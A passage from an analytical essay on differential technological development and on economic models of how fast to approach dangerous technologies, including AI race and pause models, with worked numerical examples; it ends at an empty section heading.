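Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, turned this into a policy. He thought it was probably impossible to prevent the development of any feasible technology with large commercial potential, at least if it did not rely on rare materials or large factories. A leaky ban might be good enough for chemicals that destroy ozone, but a single breach might be fatal with a self-replicating machine that could spread through the natural environment. However, people could influence how fast technologies were developed, and perhaps in what order. He therefore proposed differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up useful ones, especially those that make other technologies less hazardous. In biology, this meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics, and delaying biological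 weapons for as long as possible. He considered advances that help attack and defence equally to be neutral for security, unless a responsible country made them.

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development preprint on the concept*, defined the policy more exactly, saying that governments and others should "leverage risk-reducing interactions between technologies by affecting their relative timing". Applying this definition means judging how one technology affects the risk from another, which is often easier than deciding whether a technology is dangerous or beneficial, as Bostrom's wording requires. The journal version, Sandbrink's *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), renames the policy and uses low-emission energy as its precedent, because governments promoted some energy technologies to reduce the harm from others.

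An invented example shows why relative timing matters. Suppose that a dangerous technology arrives in year 5 and the protection against it in year 10. Until the protection arrives, the chance of disaster is 4 per cent each year, and afterwards it is zero. The chance of a disaster during a gap of *g* years is 1 − 0.96^*g*.

| What people do | Danger arrives | Protection arrives | Gap in years | Chance of disaster |
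|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Year 5 | Year 10 | 5 | 18% |
| Delay the danger by three years | Year 8 | Year 10 | 2 | 8% |
| Advance the protection by three years | Year 5 | Year 7 | 2 | 8% |
| Delay both by three years | Year 8 | Year 13 | 5 | 18% |

Delaying both technologies equally leaves the gap between them the same. A three-year pause in all research would therefore help only if the extra years lowered the risk in some other way. Bostrom suggests that civilization may be getting better at handling dangerous inventions. If institutions improved during those years and lowered the yearly risk from 4 per cent to 3, the chance of disaster over the five-year gap would fall to 14 per cent.

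The example also assumes that people can develop the protection before the danger exists, which isn't always true. If researchers can only find a cure by studying the poison, and need five years to do it, then delaying the poison delays the cure by the same amount. In that case, the only thing that helps is finding the cure faster, for instance by preparing general methods that would work on many poisons.

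### Safety, defensive and substitute technologies

Sandbrink and colleagues distinguish three kinds of technology that reduce risk:

- A safety technology modifies the dangerous technology itself. Carbon capture, for example, reduces the emissions of a power plant that still burns fossil fuel.
- A defensive technology reduces the danger without modifying its source, as a vaccine does for a pathogen.
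- A substitute technology provides similar benefits with less risk. Replacements for ozone-depleting chemicals are among Sandberg's examples.

The differences matter most when somebody wants to do harm. A safety technology works only if the people who have the dangerous technology install it and use it properly. In the 1960s the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks meant to prevent unauthorized use. Sandberg notes that the military resented them, that installation lagged for years, and that the codes may deliberately have been set to all zeros. A terrorist is much less likely than officers under orders to install a safety device on his own weapon. A vaccine, by contrast, works without the attacker's cooperation. A substitute, like technology C in the earlier dependency diagram, attracts only people who want the benefit and not the harm.

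Risk-reducing technologies can also move risk elsewhere. *Thinking Out Loud*, an online discussion, gives the examples of large cars, which protect their own passengers but increase the danger to people in small ones, and flood barriers that worsen erosion on neighbouring land. *The low‐carbon risk society* reviews the literature on three substitutes for fossil fuels (solar energy, electric vehicles and energy-saving renovations) and gives twelve ways in which each exchanges some risks for others. This doesn't show that the substitutes are worse than fossil fuels, but calling a technology less risky means judging the balance of its risks, and that judgement needs checking.

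Sandberg would rather speed up protective technologies than delay dangerous ones, partly for political reasons, since researchers resist any threat to their funding and welcome new money. He also notes that the unilateralist's curse becomes a blessing when the project is good, because a single willing funder is enough, whereas delay requires nearly everyone to cooperate. If each of 20 funders has an independent 10 per cent chance of supporting a useful defence, the chance that at least one does is 88 per cent. A later version of the Sandbrink paper, quoted in *Thinking Out Loud*, warns that delaying a technology may be difficult unless one actor, or a few coordinating actors, leads its development.

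There is good evidence that money can speed up a technology. Sandberg thinks the Manhattan and Apollo projects each saved a decade or more, although he calls them bad examples because a superpower in an arms race spent a noticeable share of its budget on them. Solar power is a more useful example. The price of solar modules has fallen by about 20 per cent with each doubling of the total number shipped, a rate that would bring it to about 11 per cent of the starting price after ten doublings. Governments that bought expensive panels early therefore helped make later ones cheap, and the same approach might work for protective equipment that people could buy in large numbers.

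Changing the order works less well when nobody knows how to build the protective technology. Sandberg, drawing on earlier work, says technological fixes tend to succeed when the technology acts directly on the cause of the problem, people can agree on whether it has worked, and research improves something that already exists. Encryption that can withstand quantum computers seems to meet all three conditions. A fully developed quantum computer could break nearly all the encryption in current use, and mathematicians have had years of warning. Sandberg describes Google, the US National Security Agency and others as racing to have new systems in place before then. The new encryption still has to arrive well before the quantum computer, because somebody can copy an encrypted message today and read it when the computer is ready.

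### Foreseeing the harm

Quantum computing is an unusually easy case because its main danger was clear long before the machines existed. In general, people who want to delay the dangerous technology must first work out which one it is, and a wrong guess makes things worse. Suppose a government in the invented example plans to delay one of the two technologies by three years but isn't sure which is the danger. If it delays the protection by mistake, the gap grows to eight years and the chance of disaster rises to 28 per cent. If it chooses by tossing a coin, the average risk is 18 per cent, the same as if it had done nothing. If it has a three-in-four chance of choosing correctly, the risk falls to about 13 per cent.

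In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described why such guesses are hard, a problem now known as the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life people could control it, but they don't know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

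Genus and Stirling complain that people cite the dilemma far more often than they read Collingridge's suggestions for dealing with it. He wanted societies to keep several technical options open, prefer technologies whose performance suffers little from mistakes, and stop any one technology from becoming entrenched, rather than rely on better prediction. Many small units, for instance, leave more room to change course than a few huge plants that need specialized and expensive infrastructure. He also valued corrigibility, meaning how easily people can discover and undo a mistake.

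This advice is sensible for most technologies, and it would have helped with fossil fuels. But it only works if people survive their mistakes and can correct them. If the first serious misuse of a technology could devastate civilization, they may have no later chance to change course, and prediction becomes necessary after all.

#### The paper on radar waves

Some predictions about technology have been badly wrong. When Havelock Ellis asked Hiram Maxim, the inventor of the machine gun, whether the gun would make war more terrible, Maxim replied that it would make war impossible. He was selling the gun, so perhaps his forecast shouldn't count for much. The case of the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev is more worrying because the experts had strong reasons to get it right.

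In the 1960s, Ufimtsev worked on how objects reflect radar. Sandberg reports that Ufimtsev was told his work had no significant military or economic value, and that military censors saw no reason to stop its open publication. The US Air Force had it translated. Greenspun's *History of Stealth Aircraft* (2016) quotes the memoir of Ben Rich, who ran Skunk Works, the secret development laboratory of the aircraft maker Lockheed. Rich says one of his engineers found the method deep inside a long, dense paper published in Moscow nine years earlier. With it, the engineer could calculate how much radar a wing's surface and edge would each reflect, and combine the two into an accurate total. The Moscow Times' *Soviet Scientist Unlocked the Secret of Stealth* reports that Rich called this "the idea that redefined aerial warfare", and dates the paper to 1966.

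Sandberg asks what hope anyone else has if military censors during the Cold War could not see the use of stealth. He describes the research as an attempt to create surfaces that do not reflect radar, and it is hard to see how a military censor could miss the point of that. The mistake looks a little more understandable in Rich's account, where the American engineer found a method of calculation useful. Its importance depended on somebody else wanting to design an entire aircraft around it. People also remember this case because the censors were wrong. Nobody tells stories about the many papers they cleared that turned out to be dull, so we can't use this case to judge how often such decisions fail.

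#### When prediction is easier

Sandberg accepts that prediction is often unreliable, but he names conditions that make it easier, such as when the risk comes from a defining feature of the technology. Physicists could foresee that nuclear weapons would be far more destructive than conventional ones because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones. Similarly, gain-of-function research that makes dangerous pathogens more transmissible carries an obvious risk of an accident with such a pathogen.

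Prediction is also easier when a technology improves in small steps, because people can extrapolate from earlier versions. The cost of reading DNA has fallen so steadily that Sandberg expects it to become nearly impossible to keep one's genome private. And when a technology spreads slowly, or reaches some places before others, people can see the harm and respond, as they did by adding seat belts to cars.

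These conditions cover many cases but leave out some of the most important ones. In the "easy nukes" example, physicists would have known from the energy in the atom that a bomb would be terrible, but not that anybody could make one from glass and a battery. Szilard would have learned that only by having the idea, and by then it might have been too late. General scientific methods such as Ufimtsev's are difficult because their effects depend on what other people later combine them with. Sandberg says that differential development works less well for technologies with such indirect effects.

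### Mapping the technology tree

Ćirković thinks people could do much better if they mapped possible technologies in advance. The map would resemble the "tech tree" in a strategy game, a diagram of which inventions lead to others. He objects that Bostrom treats invention as essentially random and then looks for ways to control whatever is invented. He argues that it would make more sense to identify the catastrophic technologies, the black balls in Bostrom's urn, and avoid inventing them.

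Ćirković uses the example of a car mechanic to answer those who think this is hopelessly complicated. A car has tens of thousands of parts, but a good mechanic can repair it without knowing every part in detail, because he knows what each group of parts does and which ones tend to fail. Ćirković also thinks technology is easier to map than abstract science or art, because engineers have to develop, test and improve each device in steps they can explain.

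Parts of such a map exist. Companies draw up roadmaps for particular technologies, survey panels of experts and search patents for trends. Ćirković's main example is a study of the aerospace industry that ranked alternative technologies by several criteria, using a mathematical method that allows for vague and conflicting judgements. Researchers in "exploratory engineering" work out which devices known physics would permit, even if nobody can build them yet. But ranking an industry's known alternatives is very different from finding unknown dangers, and Ćirković admits that the comprehensive map he wants is still far off. He illustrates it with Karl Schroeder's science-fiction novel *Lady of Mazes*, whose heroine can call up any invention and see all the others that it requires.

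A map of technologies may well miss the ones nobody has predicted. Ćirković himself raises the objection that such technologies probably have little connection with existing knowledge. He replies that experts have often been wrong about what is impossible. Auguste Comte said nobody would ever learn the chemical composition of distant stars, Orville Wright said no aircraft would fly from New York to Paris, and von Neumann concluded in 1949 that computers had reached their limits. Ćirković therefore puts the burden of proof on the sceptic.

 

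These mistakes could equally support the opposite conclusion. Wright knew as much about aircraft as anyone alive, yet he could not foresee what they would do within a few decades. Experts like him would draw the map. The mechanic works on a machine that somebody has already designed, and he has seen hundreds like it break down, but nobody has watched a civilization go through the later branches of the technology tree.

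A map that marked every black ball clearly enough for governments to avoid it might also show the apocalyptic residual where to look, much as Szilard's warnings would have spread the secret in "easy nukes". The mapmakers could keep the map secret, but they would need many specialists, and a secret becomes harder to keep as more people know it. A vaguer map would be safer to publish but less useful for deciding what to delay.

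It might be better to map defences first. Researchers could publish a list of those that work against whole classes of danger, such as vaccines against an entire family of viruses, without explaining how to build any particular weapon. The list would still reveal some vulnerabilities, but much less than a catalogue of black balls would. Ćirković says that even a perfect map could only show where it is relatively safe to go, and could not guarantee that people would go there.

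### Antidotes from broad progress

Some advocates of rapid progress think this planning is unnecessary and could even do harm. In their view, most dangerous technologies have several possible antidotes. For example, better vaccines, better protective equipment or stronger immune systems could each protect people from an engineered pathogen. Since nobody knows which antidote will work or where it will come from, they think people should explore as many fields as possible, as fast as possible. They also argue that a government that tries to hold back dangerous research will often hold back the antidotes too, and that the people most likely to obey are those with peaceful purposes.

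Part of the argument is that drawing more balls at once is safer. If an urn contains only a black ball and its antidote, and people draw one ball at a time, there is an even chance that the black ball comes out first. If they draw both at once, they always have the antidote. This is correct, but the effect is smaller in a larger urn. Suppose there are 100 balls, including one black ball and its antidote, and people draw them at random in batches of ten. The chance that the black ball comes out in an earlier batch than the antidote is 45 per cent, compared with 50 per cent when people draw one ball at a time. With batches of fifty, it is still 25 per cent.

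Changing the speed of research has a larger effect. If all research went twice as fast, the five-year gap in the invented example would shrink to two and a half years, and the chance of disaster would fall from 18 per cent to about 10. At half speed, the gap would grow to ten years and the chance of disaster to 34 per cent. Slowing all research is therefore worse than postponing it all by the same number of years, because postponing leaves the gap unchanged.

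But this assumes that the yearly risk stays at 4 per cent however fast people work. If the danger comes from experiments and new products, doubling the pace might double the yearly risk as well. Then the chance of disaster over the shorter gap would be about 19 per cent, and the benefit would disappear. The best overall speed depends heavily on which assumption is closer to the truth, and economists have modelled how to choose it. Legislatures and vaccine factories might also fail to keep up with faster laboratories.

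The argument about regulators is stronger. A rule that delays dangerous biology and vaccine research equally leaves the gap between them unchanged, and one that mostly restrains careful laboratories may widen it. This is a good reason to prefer narrow restrictions and spend more on protection, but not to ignore what people do know. A vaccine is clearly more protective than a biological weapon, and people can follow Bostrom's advice not to work on bioweapons without predicting the future. Sandberg and his co-authors claim only that differential development is one lens for finding policies, which people should then examine more broadly.

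Planners and advocates of rapid progress both rely on each dangerous technology having an antidote. The advocates sometimes argue that there are so many useful inventions for each dangerous one that an antidote must exist somewhere among them. But a million inventions that improve cooking or transport would not stop a pathogen. The advocates also assume that a technologically mature civilization, one that has developed nearly everything it can, would be safe. It would be safe only if every danger had an antidote, which is the point in dispute.

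Bostrom says that differential development is not enough on its own if protection is much harder to develop than the means of destruction, or if destruction keeps the advantage even at technological maturity. Suppose the protection in the invented example never arrives. Fifty years after the danger appears, the chance that a disaster has happened is 87 per cent. If people had delayed the danger by three years, the chance by that date would be 85 per cent. The extra three years are worth having, but people would need to use them for something other than waiting for protection.

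Bostrom's definition of technology includes institutional designs as well as machines. On that definition, every dangerous technology might have an antidote, but for some the only antidote might be the kind of policing or global authority he describes. Faster laboratory research would not necessarily bring about such policing or authority sooner, or make it safer to live under.

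## Economic models of how fast to approach a dangerous technology

In the invented example of a danger and its antidote, faster research was safer only if the yearly risk did not rise in proportion. Economists have modeled how fast a society should move in such a situation. Their answers depend largely on whether the danger comes from living at some stage of technology or from moving to the next.

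### State risk and transition risk

Bostrom distinguishes *state risk*, which builds up for as long as a condition lasts, from *step risk*, which comes from moving from one condition to another and which some economists call *transition risk*. Two nuclear powers with missiles ready to launch face state risk because each year brings another chance of a false alarm. A laboratory that switches on a machine nobody understands faces transition risk, and the danger may be over if nothing goes wrong at that moment.

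Suppose that the state risk is 1 per cent a year and that reaching a safe stage takes 50 years. The chance of catastrophe on the way is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39 per cent. If people get there in 25 years, the chance is about 22 per cent. Now suppose that the years themselves are safe, but people have to carry out 50 experiments to reach the safe stage, each with a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe. The total risk is again about 39 per cent, and finishing in half the time does not reduce it. If haste makes people careless and the risk per experiment rises to 1.5 per cent, the total rises to 53 per cent.

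A halt removes transition risk for as long as it lasts, but state risk goes on accumulating. Most real dangers probably involve both.

### Growth and long-run survival

The economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) begin *Existential Risk and Growth* with state risk alone. They call the risk of existential catastrophe at each moment the hazard rate, δ, and assume that it depends only on the level of technology, *A*. The probability that civilization never suffers such a catastrophe is

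*S* = e^(−*X*), where *X* = ∫ δ(*A*) d*t*

*X* is the cumulative risk over all future time. If the hazard stays at 1 per cent a year forever, *X* is infinite and catastrophe is certain to happen eventually. If it starts at 1 per cent and halves every 50 years, *X* is 0.72, and civilization has a 49 per cent chance of surviving indefinitely.

To see what speed does, they add up the risk by level of technology instead of by year:

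*X* = ∫ δ(*A*) / *Ȧ* d*A*

*Ȧ* is the speed of progress at each level. Each level contributes its hazard multiplied by the time people spend there, so moving twice as fast halves the contribution. In the example, doubling the speed would make the hazard halve every 25 years and raise the chance of survival from 49 to 70 per cent.

If *X* is finite, speeding up makes survival more likely, even when it brings the most dangerous years closer and so looks reckless to people alive at the time. If *X* is infinite, catastrophe will happen anyway, and a temporary acceleration cannot make it more likely. A permanent acceleration, however, might make *X* finite and survival possible. For instance, if the hazard is inversely proportional to *A*, then *X* is infinite when *A* grows in proportion to time, but finite when *A* grows with the square of time.

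Stopping technological development makes catastrophe certain in this model, because any yearly risk above zero eventually produces one if it lasts forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. The yearly risk might have been much lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again, and after enough repetitions one would presumably end in catastrophe.

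The case against stagnation depends on it lasting forever. In the online discussion *leopold aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth*, a commenter objects that if risk is low today and the peak ahead is very high, it might be better to stop before the climb. Suppose that people could stop at a hazard of 0.01 per cent a year, while crossing the peak would carry a 39 per cent chance of catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe over a thousand years of stagnation would be under 10 per cent, and it would take about 5,000 years to reach 39 per cent. Stagnation would eventually be riskier than crossing, but people would have a few thousand years to look for a safer way across. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that concern for the short term can justify slowing down.

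They also give a counterexample to their own result, in which safety measures improve at a rate that doesn't depend on the rest of technology. The hazard is *A* × *x*, where technology, *A*, grows as (1 + *t*)^*k* and *x* falls as (1 + *t*)^−2 as safety improves. With *k* = 0.5, the cumulative risk is 2, and civilization's chance of surviving is about 14 per cent. If technology accelerates so that *k* = 1.5, the cumulative risk becomes infinite and the chance of survival falls to zero. Acceleration therefore helps only if it also speeds up protection, which is the same condition that determined whether the gap between a danger and its antidote would shrink.

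#### Whether a richer society would buy safety

Nothing so far gives a reason to expect the hazard to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add a planner, an imaginary government that can give up some consumption to reduce risk. Technology determines how much people could consume, and the planner lets them consume a fraction *x* of it, so that *C* = *A* × *x*. The hazard is

δ = δ̄ *A*^α *x*^β, with β > α > 0 and β > 1

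where δ̄ is a constant. If *x* stays the same, every advance in technology makes the world more dangerous. But one can replace *x* by *C*/*A*, which gives

δ = δ̄ *C*^β / *A*^(β − α)

Because β is larger than α, the hazard falls as technology improves if people hold their consumption steady and spend the rest on safety. For example, let α = 1, β = 2 and the initial hazard be 1 per cent a year, with technology growing by 2 per cent a year. A society that never raised its consumption would face a cumulative hazard of 0.5, which gives it a 61 per cent chance of surviving indefinitely.

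A planner would not normally go that far, but would move in that direction as people got richer, because an extra unit of consumption is worth less to a rich person than to a poor one and a rich society has more to lose. The hazard rises at first, while people are poor and eager for growth, and falls later. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve, and have used it to describe pollution that rises and then falls as a country develops. With faster growth, a society reaches the safer part of the curve sooner. People who expect faster growth also have a reason to be more careful today, because the future they might lose is worth more.

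There is some evidence that rich countries have begun to behave like this. Clancy notes that health has taken a rising share of both research and general spending, and that the cost of complying with major health, safety and environmental regulations has risen sharply since 1970. But growing wealth may do much less to prevent worldwide dangers such as pandemics, because someone who pays to make a pandemic less likely shares the benefit with eight billion others, while someone who pays for a heart operation gets most of the benefit.

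An early draft, Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2019), already contained the rising and falling curve. The philosopher David Thorstad, according to an online *Summary* of his work, considered this the best argument that present dangers are temporary, but objected that the model tied risk to consumption, while the most worrying risks probably come from technology. In the 2024 version, the hazard depends directly on technology, which answers the objection as stated.

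But Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that β exceeds α without measuring it, so they still don't provide the justification Thorstad wanted. If α were larger, the hazard would keep rising even if consumption stood still, and people could become safer only by getting poorer and poorer.

The planner is also much better coordinated than the companies and governments that develop technology. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence. Above a critical market size, the firms race even though they expect success to leave them worse off. Giving each firm more resources always brings the technology sooner, but whether this raises or lowers the risk of doom once it arrives depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size.

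#### When speed itself is dangerous

In conference slides on the same work, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) turn to transition risk and write the hazard as

δ = *Ȧ*^ζ *f*(*A*, *x*)

The exponent ζ measures how strongly speed raises the hazard at each moment. Going faster also shortens the period of exposure, so the cumulative hazard is proportional to speed raised to the power ζ − 1. If ζ = 1, as with the fifty experiments that each carry a fixed risk, the two effects cancel. If ζ = 2, doubling the speed doubles the cumulative hazard, which raises a 39 per cent chance of catastrophe to 63 per cent.

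When both kinds of risk are present, there may be a best speed. Suppose that at the present speed, state risk adds 0.4 to cumulative risk, transition risk adds 0.1, and ζ = 2.

| Speed | State risk | Transition risk | Cumulative risk | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the present speed | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 57% |
| Present speed | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 39% |
| Twice the present speed | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 33% |
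| Four times the present speed | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 39% |

People in this example should double their speed but not quadruple it. If state risk started at 0.1 and transition risk at 0.4 instead, they would do best to halve it.

In a revised version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimizes risk "is typically positive and may easily be high". In 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), the business writer Web Smith quotes their statement that this rate remains positive as long as there is any state risk. Smith concludes that slowing technological progress usually makes civilization more likely to fail. That doesn't follow, because a rate above zero may still be below the current one. Finding out whether it is would require estimates of both risks and of ζ, which don't exist for the world as a whole.

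### How much risk growth is worth

Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask which speed gives civilization the best chance of surviving. In *The A.I. Dilemma: Growth versus Existential Risk* (2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones instead asks how much risk people should accept in return for the growth that artificial intelligence might bring. According to the newsletter post *AI acceleration*, he concludes that most people dislike risk enough that they should be very cautious about accepting it for economic gains, and that even infinite wealth might not justify a risk of extinction. Jones makes an exception for AI that helps people live longer.

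A hypothetical example shows how even infinite wealth could fail to justify a risk of extinction. Suppose that a person's well-being is 6 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's. Well-being is then 5 today and can never exceed 6, however much consumption grows. If extinction counts as zero, nobody should accept more than a one-in-six chance of it, about 17 per cent, in return for any amount of wealth. But if well-being is 5 + ln *c*, it has no upper limit, and the acceptable risk rises to 32 per cent for a tenfold increase in consumption and 58 per cent for a thousandfold increase.

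Economists measure this difference with a coefficient of risk aversion, θ, which is 2 in the first case and 1 in the second. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) confirms that 1 is an important dividing line. In one of its models, the extinction hazard rises with consumption towards a limit, and a planner decides how high a limit to tolerate. If θ is above 1, the planner tolerates only a very low limit, however much faster the economy grows. If θ is 1 or below, the planner tolerates a much higher limit, and faster growth raises it further.

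Extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra wealth, so they can justify a greater risk. Someone who expects to live another 40 years, or another 80 with the help of AI, breaks even at a 50 per cent chance of immediate death if only the number of years matters. But this calculation counts only people who are already alive. Anyone who cares about later generations would consider extinction far worse than their own death, and would accept less risk.

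Trammell and Aschenbrenner object that Jones assumes the trade-off exists. Caution is less safe than it looks if declining to build AI carries dangers of its own. If a world without AI has a 10 per cent chance of some other catastrophe, which AI would prevent, the most risk anyone should accept in the first example rises from 17 to 25 per cent, but the trade-off remains.

### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

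Both approaches treat the size of the danger as known. If people expect to learn more about a technology and cannot undo a decision to use it, they have another reason to delay. Waiting lets them refuse the technology if the news is bad. Economists call the value of keeping that choice open the *option value* of waiting.

In a simple example, people will use a technology for two years, on any scale from 0 to 10. It has a 60 per cent chance of being good, in which case each unit of scale brings a gain of 1 a year, and a 40 per cent chance of being bad, in which case each unit does harm of 1 a year. People can increase the scale later but never reduce it. After the first year they may find out whether the technology is good or bad. The expected total gain depends on how they find out.

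| Scale in the first year | If the truth emerges with time | If the truth emerges only through use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 2 |
| 1 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 4 | 4 |

Someone who considered only the first year would choose the full scale, because the odds are favourable. If the truth emerges with time, it is better to wait until the second year to start. If it emerges only through use, nothing is learned by waiting, so the best policy is to start very small, then expand fully if the news is good and stay small if it is bad.

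Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) is the best-known economic treatment of learning by waiting. In such a model, people learn about a technology over time whether or not they use it, so adopting it more slowly means they lose some of its benefits but learn just as much. The model's weakest assumption is that learning does not depend on use. Some side effects of a drug, for example, appear only after many people have taken it.

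In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow both ways of learning to happen at once and to affect each other. New evidence might change how people interpret an earlier trial, and a side effect might appear only after enough people have used the technology for long enough.

#### Why a cap works better than a tax

In their model, a firm decides in each period how far to scale up a technology, and it can't scale back down. Society's gain is *v*, which rises with scale if the technology is good and falls if it is bad. The firm's gain is *g*(*v*), where *g* is increasing and convex, so gains matter relatively more to the firm than losses, perhaps because it keeps a large share of the profits or because other people bear much of the harm. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator, who doesn't know what else the firm has learned or exactly what it wants.

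Suppose, in the two-year example, that the truth can be learned only through use and that the firm counts half of the harm. It expects 8 from starting at the full scale of 10 and 6.2 from starting at 1, so it starts at 10, and society gets 4 instead of 5.8. With a first-year tax of 0.3 per unit, this firm would start at 1, but a firm that counted only a tenth of the harm would still start at 10. A tax of 3 per unit would prevent that, but the first firm would then start at 0 and nobody would learn anything. With a first-year cap of 1 instead, both firms would start at 1.

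Koh and Sanguanmoo prove a general version of this. The regulator works out the path of scale that would be best for society given only what the regulator knows, and sets that path as the limit. The firm pays nothing below the limit and is forbidden to go above it, which the model represents as an infinite charge. The limit moves when new information arrives through use or the passage of time. Since scale cannot fall, the gap between the current scale and the limit is the most the firm can add in that period, hence the name "adaptive speed limit".

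They show that no other policy has a better worst case, taken over everything the firm might know and want. The proof has two parts:

- One possibility is that the firm knows nothing the regulator doesn't. The regulator then cannot do better than to choose the path directly, so no policy can guarantee society more than that path would bring.
- With the speed limit in place, the firm either goes up to the limit, which gives society exactly that path, or holds back. Because the firm is more eager than society, anything that persuades the firm to hold back is a good enough reason for society too. A firm that counts half the harm will want to stop for the sake of the current year only when it thinks the chance of a good technology is below one in three. Society would want to stop at anything below one in two.

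The harder part of the proof concerns a firm that might profit from expanding today but waits to keep its options open, because bad news may come next year. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that society gains from this kind of delay as well.

Other policies can match this guarantee, but only the speed limit is also what Koh and Sanguanmoo call time-consistent, meaning that the regulator will not later want to break its promises. This second theorem applies when there are finitely many possible scales. Any equally good policy has to impose the same limit and let the firm reach it without a net penalty. If the policy also made payments more favourable as the firm scaled up, a firm with bad news might expand just to benefit from them. The regulator would then do better to flatten the payments, which leaves a plain speed limit. Time-consistency matters in practice because a firm that doubts the regulator's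 promises may behave differently from the start, in the hope of changing the rules.

In an extension of the model, a bad technology can become good over time as people build institutions or find technical remedies, but this happens more slowly the further the technology has spread. Waiting then provides protection as well as information, and the best policy is still a speed limit.

The guarantee is only as good as the regulator's judgement, since it equals what the regulator would achieve by choosing the path alone. A regulator who badly underestimates the danger will set the limit too high, and an eager firm will go right up to it. The model also has only one firm, under one authority. If twenty firms in different countries could scale up the technology and the limit applied to three, the result would have little bearing on what the others did. Koh and Sanguanmoo acknowledge that they leave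 open where to set limits, who should decide and how to enforce them.

### A ceiling on risk and a deadline

A regulator worried about rivals may want to limit delay as well as danger. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks whether it can promise both. He models one AI company that divides its compute (its chips and data centres) among serving customers, making its AI more capable, and safety research. The catastrophe is a permanent loss of human control, and its hazard per month is

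λ = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) *Ḟ*] e^(−*S*)

*F* is the capability of the best model and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. The term *h* is state risk, the danger of having a model of that capability in operation. The term with *k* is transition risk (Gan calls it step hazard), the danger of training a more capable one. Safety knowledge reduces both in the same proportion, so adding about 0.69 to *S* halves the total hazard.

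Gan takes his numbers from the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Without regulation, the company takes 18 months to go from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms the top experts at practically everything, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A rival would need about a year to catch up, so no milestone may arrive more than 12 months late. The ceiling on hazard is 0.0492 a month, or roughly a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe each month.

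Without safety knowledge, the state risk of the final model alone would be about 57 times the ceiling, so the company has to halve it about 5.8 times. If all its compute went to safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, and the company would need at least 17.2 of the 30 months available. If the productivity of safety research were less than 0.57 times Gan's fitted value, no policy could keep both promises.

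Gan then describes a policy that comes fairly close to this minimum. For the first year, the company puts all its compute into safety research and does not make its AI more capable. It then follows its original path a year late. Because compute doubles every six months, the company has four times as much by then, so the original research takes an eighth of its compute instead of half. The rest goes to safety research. This works if the productivity of safety research is at least 0.69 times the fitted value. At that level, the chance of catastrophe is 8 per cent, compared with 75 per cent at full speed with the fitted productivity. Customers get nothing until the end of the 30 months and lose 13 per cent of the value of five years' services.

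The timing of a pause matters a great deal in this scenario. Gan values a month of pause as

*mA* − *w*

where *m* is the safety knowledge that people gain in the month, *A* is the cumulative hazard still ahead, and *w* is the hazard of standing still. (*A* is not the level of technology here.) At the start, with the usual share of compute in safety research, this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. From month 15.9 onwards it is negative. By then the existing model is already very dangerous, and little of the journey remains for new knowledge to protect. A year's pause at the start, with the freed compute going to safety, reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 per cent. If nobody learned anything during the pause, it would only add state risk.

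It may be better to wait before pausing if stronger AI makes safety research more productive. When Gan assumes that this productivity triples over the period and that half of early knowledge becomes useless, the best time to begin the pause moves to month 9.2. But waiting until then lowers the chance of catastrophe only slightly, from 30 per cent for a pause at the start to 27 per cent.

Gan emphasizes that nobody has measured how productive safety research is in these units, and he describes the scenario's figures as consequences of somebody else's judgements. He also assumes that the company follows the rules, that compute grows regardless, and that the danger ends when the final model is complete. The last assumption seems especially optimistic. If an AI that outperforms every expert remained dangerous for years, state risk would keep building up after he stops counting it.

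### The returns to science

Clancy weighs the ordinary benefits of science as a whole against the danger of engineered pandemics. Faster science makes people richer and healthier sooner, but it also brings forward what he calls the time of perils, when more people become able to design deadly viruses and the yearly risk suddenly jumps. In his preferred model, a dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone earning $50,000 a year.

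Clancy finds that, if no catastrophe could end civilization, benefits of that size would make faster science worthwhile as long as the new dangers killed fewer than about 0.15 per cent of people each year. That is about 12 million deaths a year in a population of eight billion. The death rates in the forecasts he considers best are substantially lower.

The possibility of extinction makes it much less clear whether to accelerate science. Clancy compares forecasts from specialists in the relevant fields with those from "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate short-term predictions. The specialists put the yearly risk of death about 20 times higher than the superforecasters do, and the yearly risk of extinction about 140 times higher. Under the specialists' estimates, one version of the model implies that people who value the future at more than 100 years of present human welfare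 should not accelerate science. Under the superforecasters' estimates, the same conclusion holds only for people who value the future far more highly.

The value of the future matters so much because the model multiplies it by the risk of extinction. An extra one-in-10,000 chance of extinction is equivalent to losing less than four days of present welfare if the future is worth 100 years, and 100 years of welfare if it is worth a million. Clancy says there is little relevant evidence about what the long-run future is worth, so someone who has no view on that cannot use his model to settle the question. He leans towards the superforecasters, but a reader who trusts the specialists can use the same equations to reach the opposite conclusion.

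### Crossing the dangerous stage or going around it

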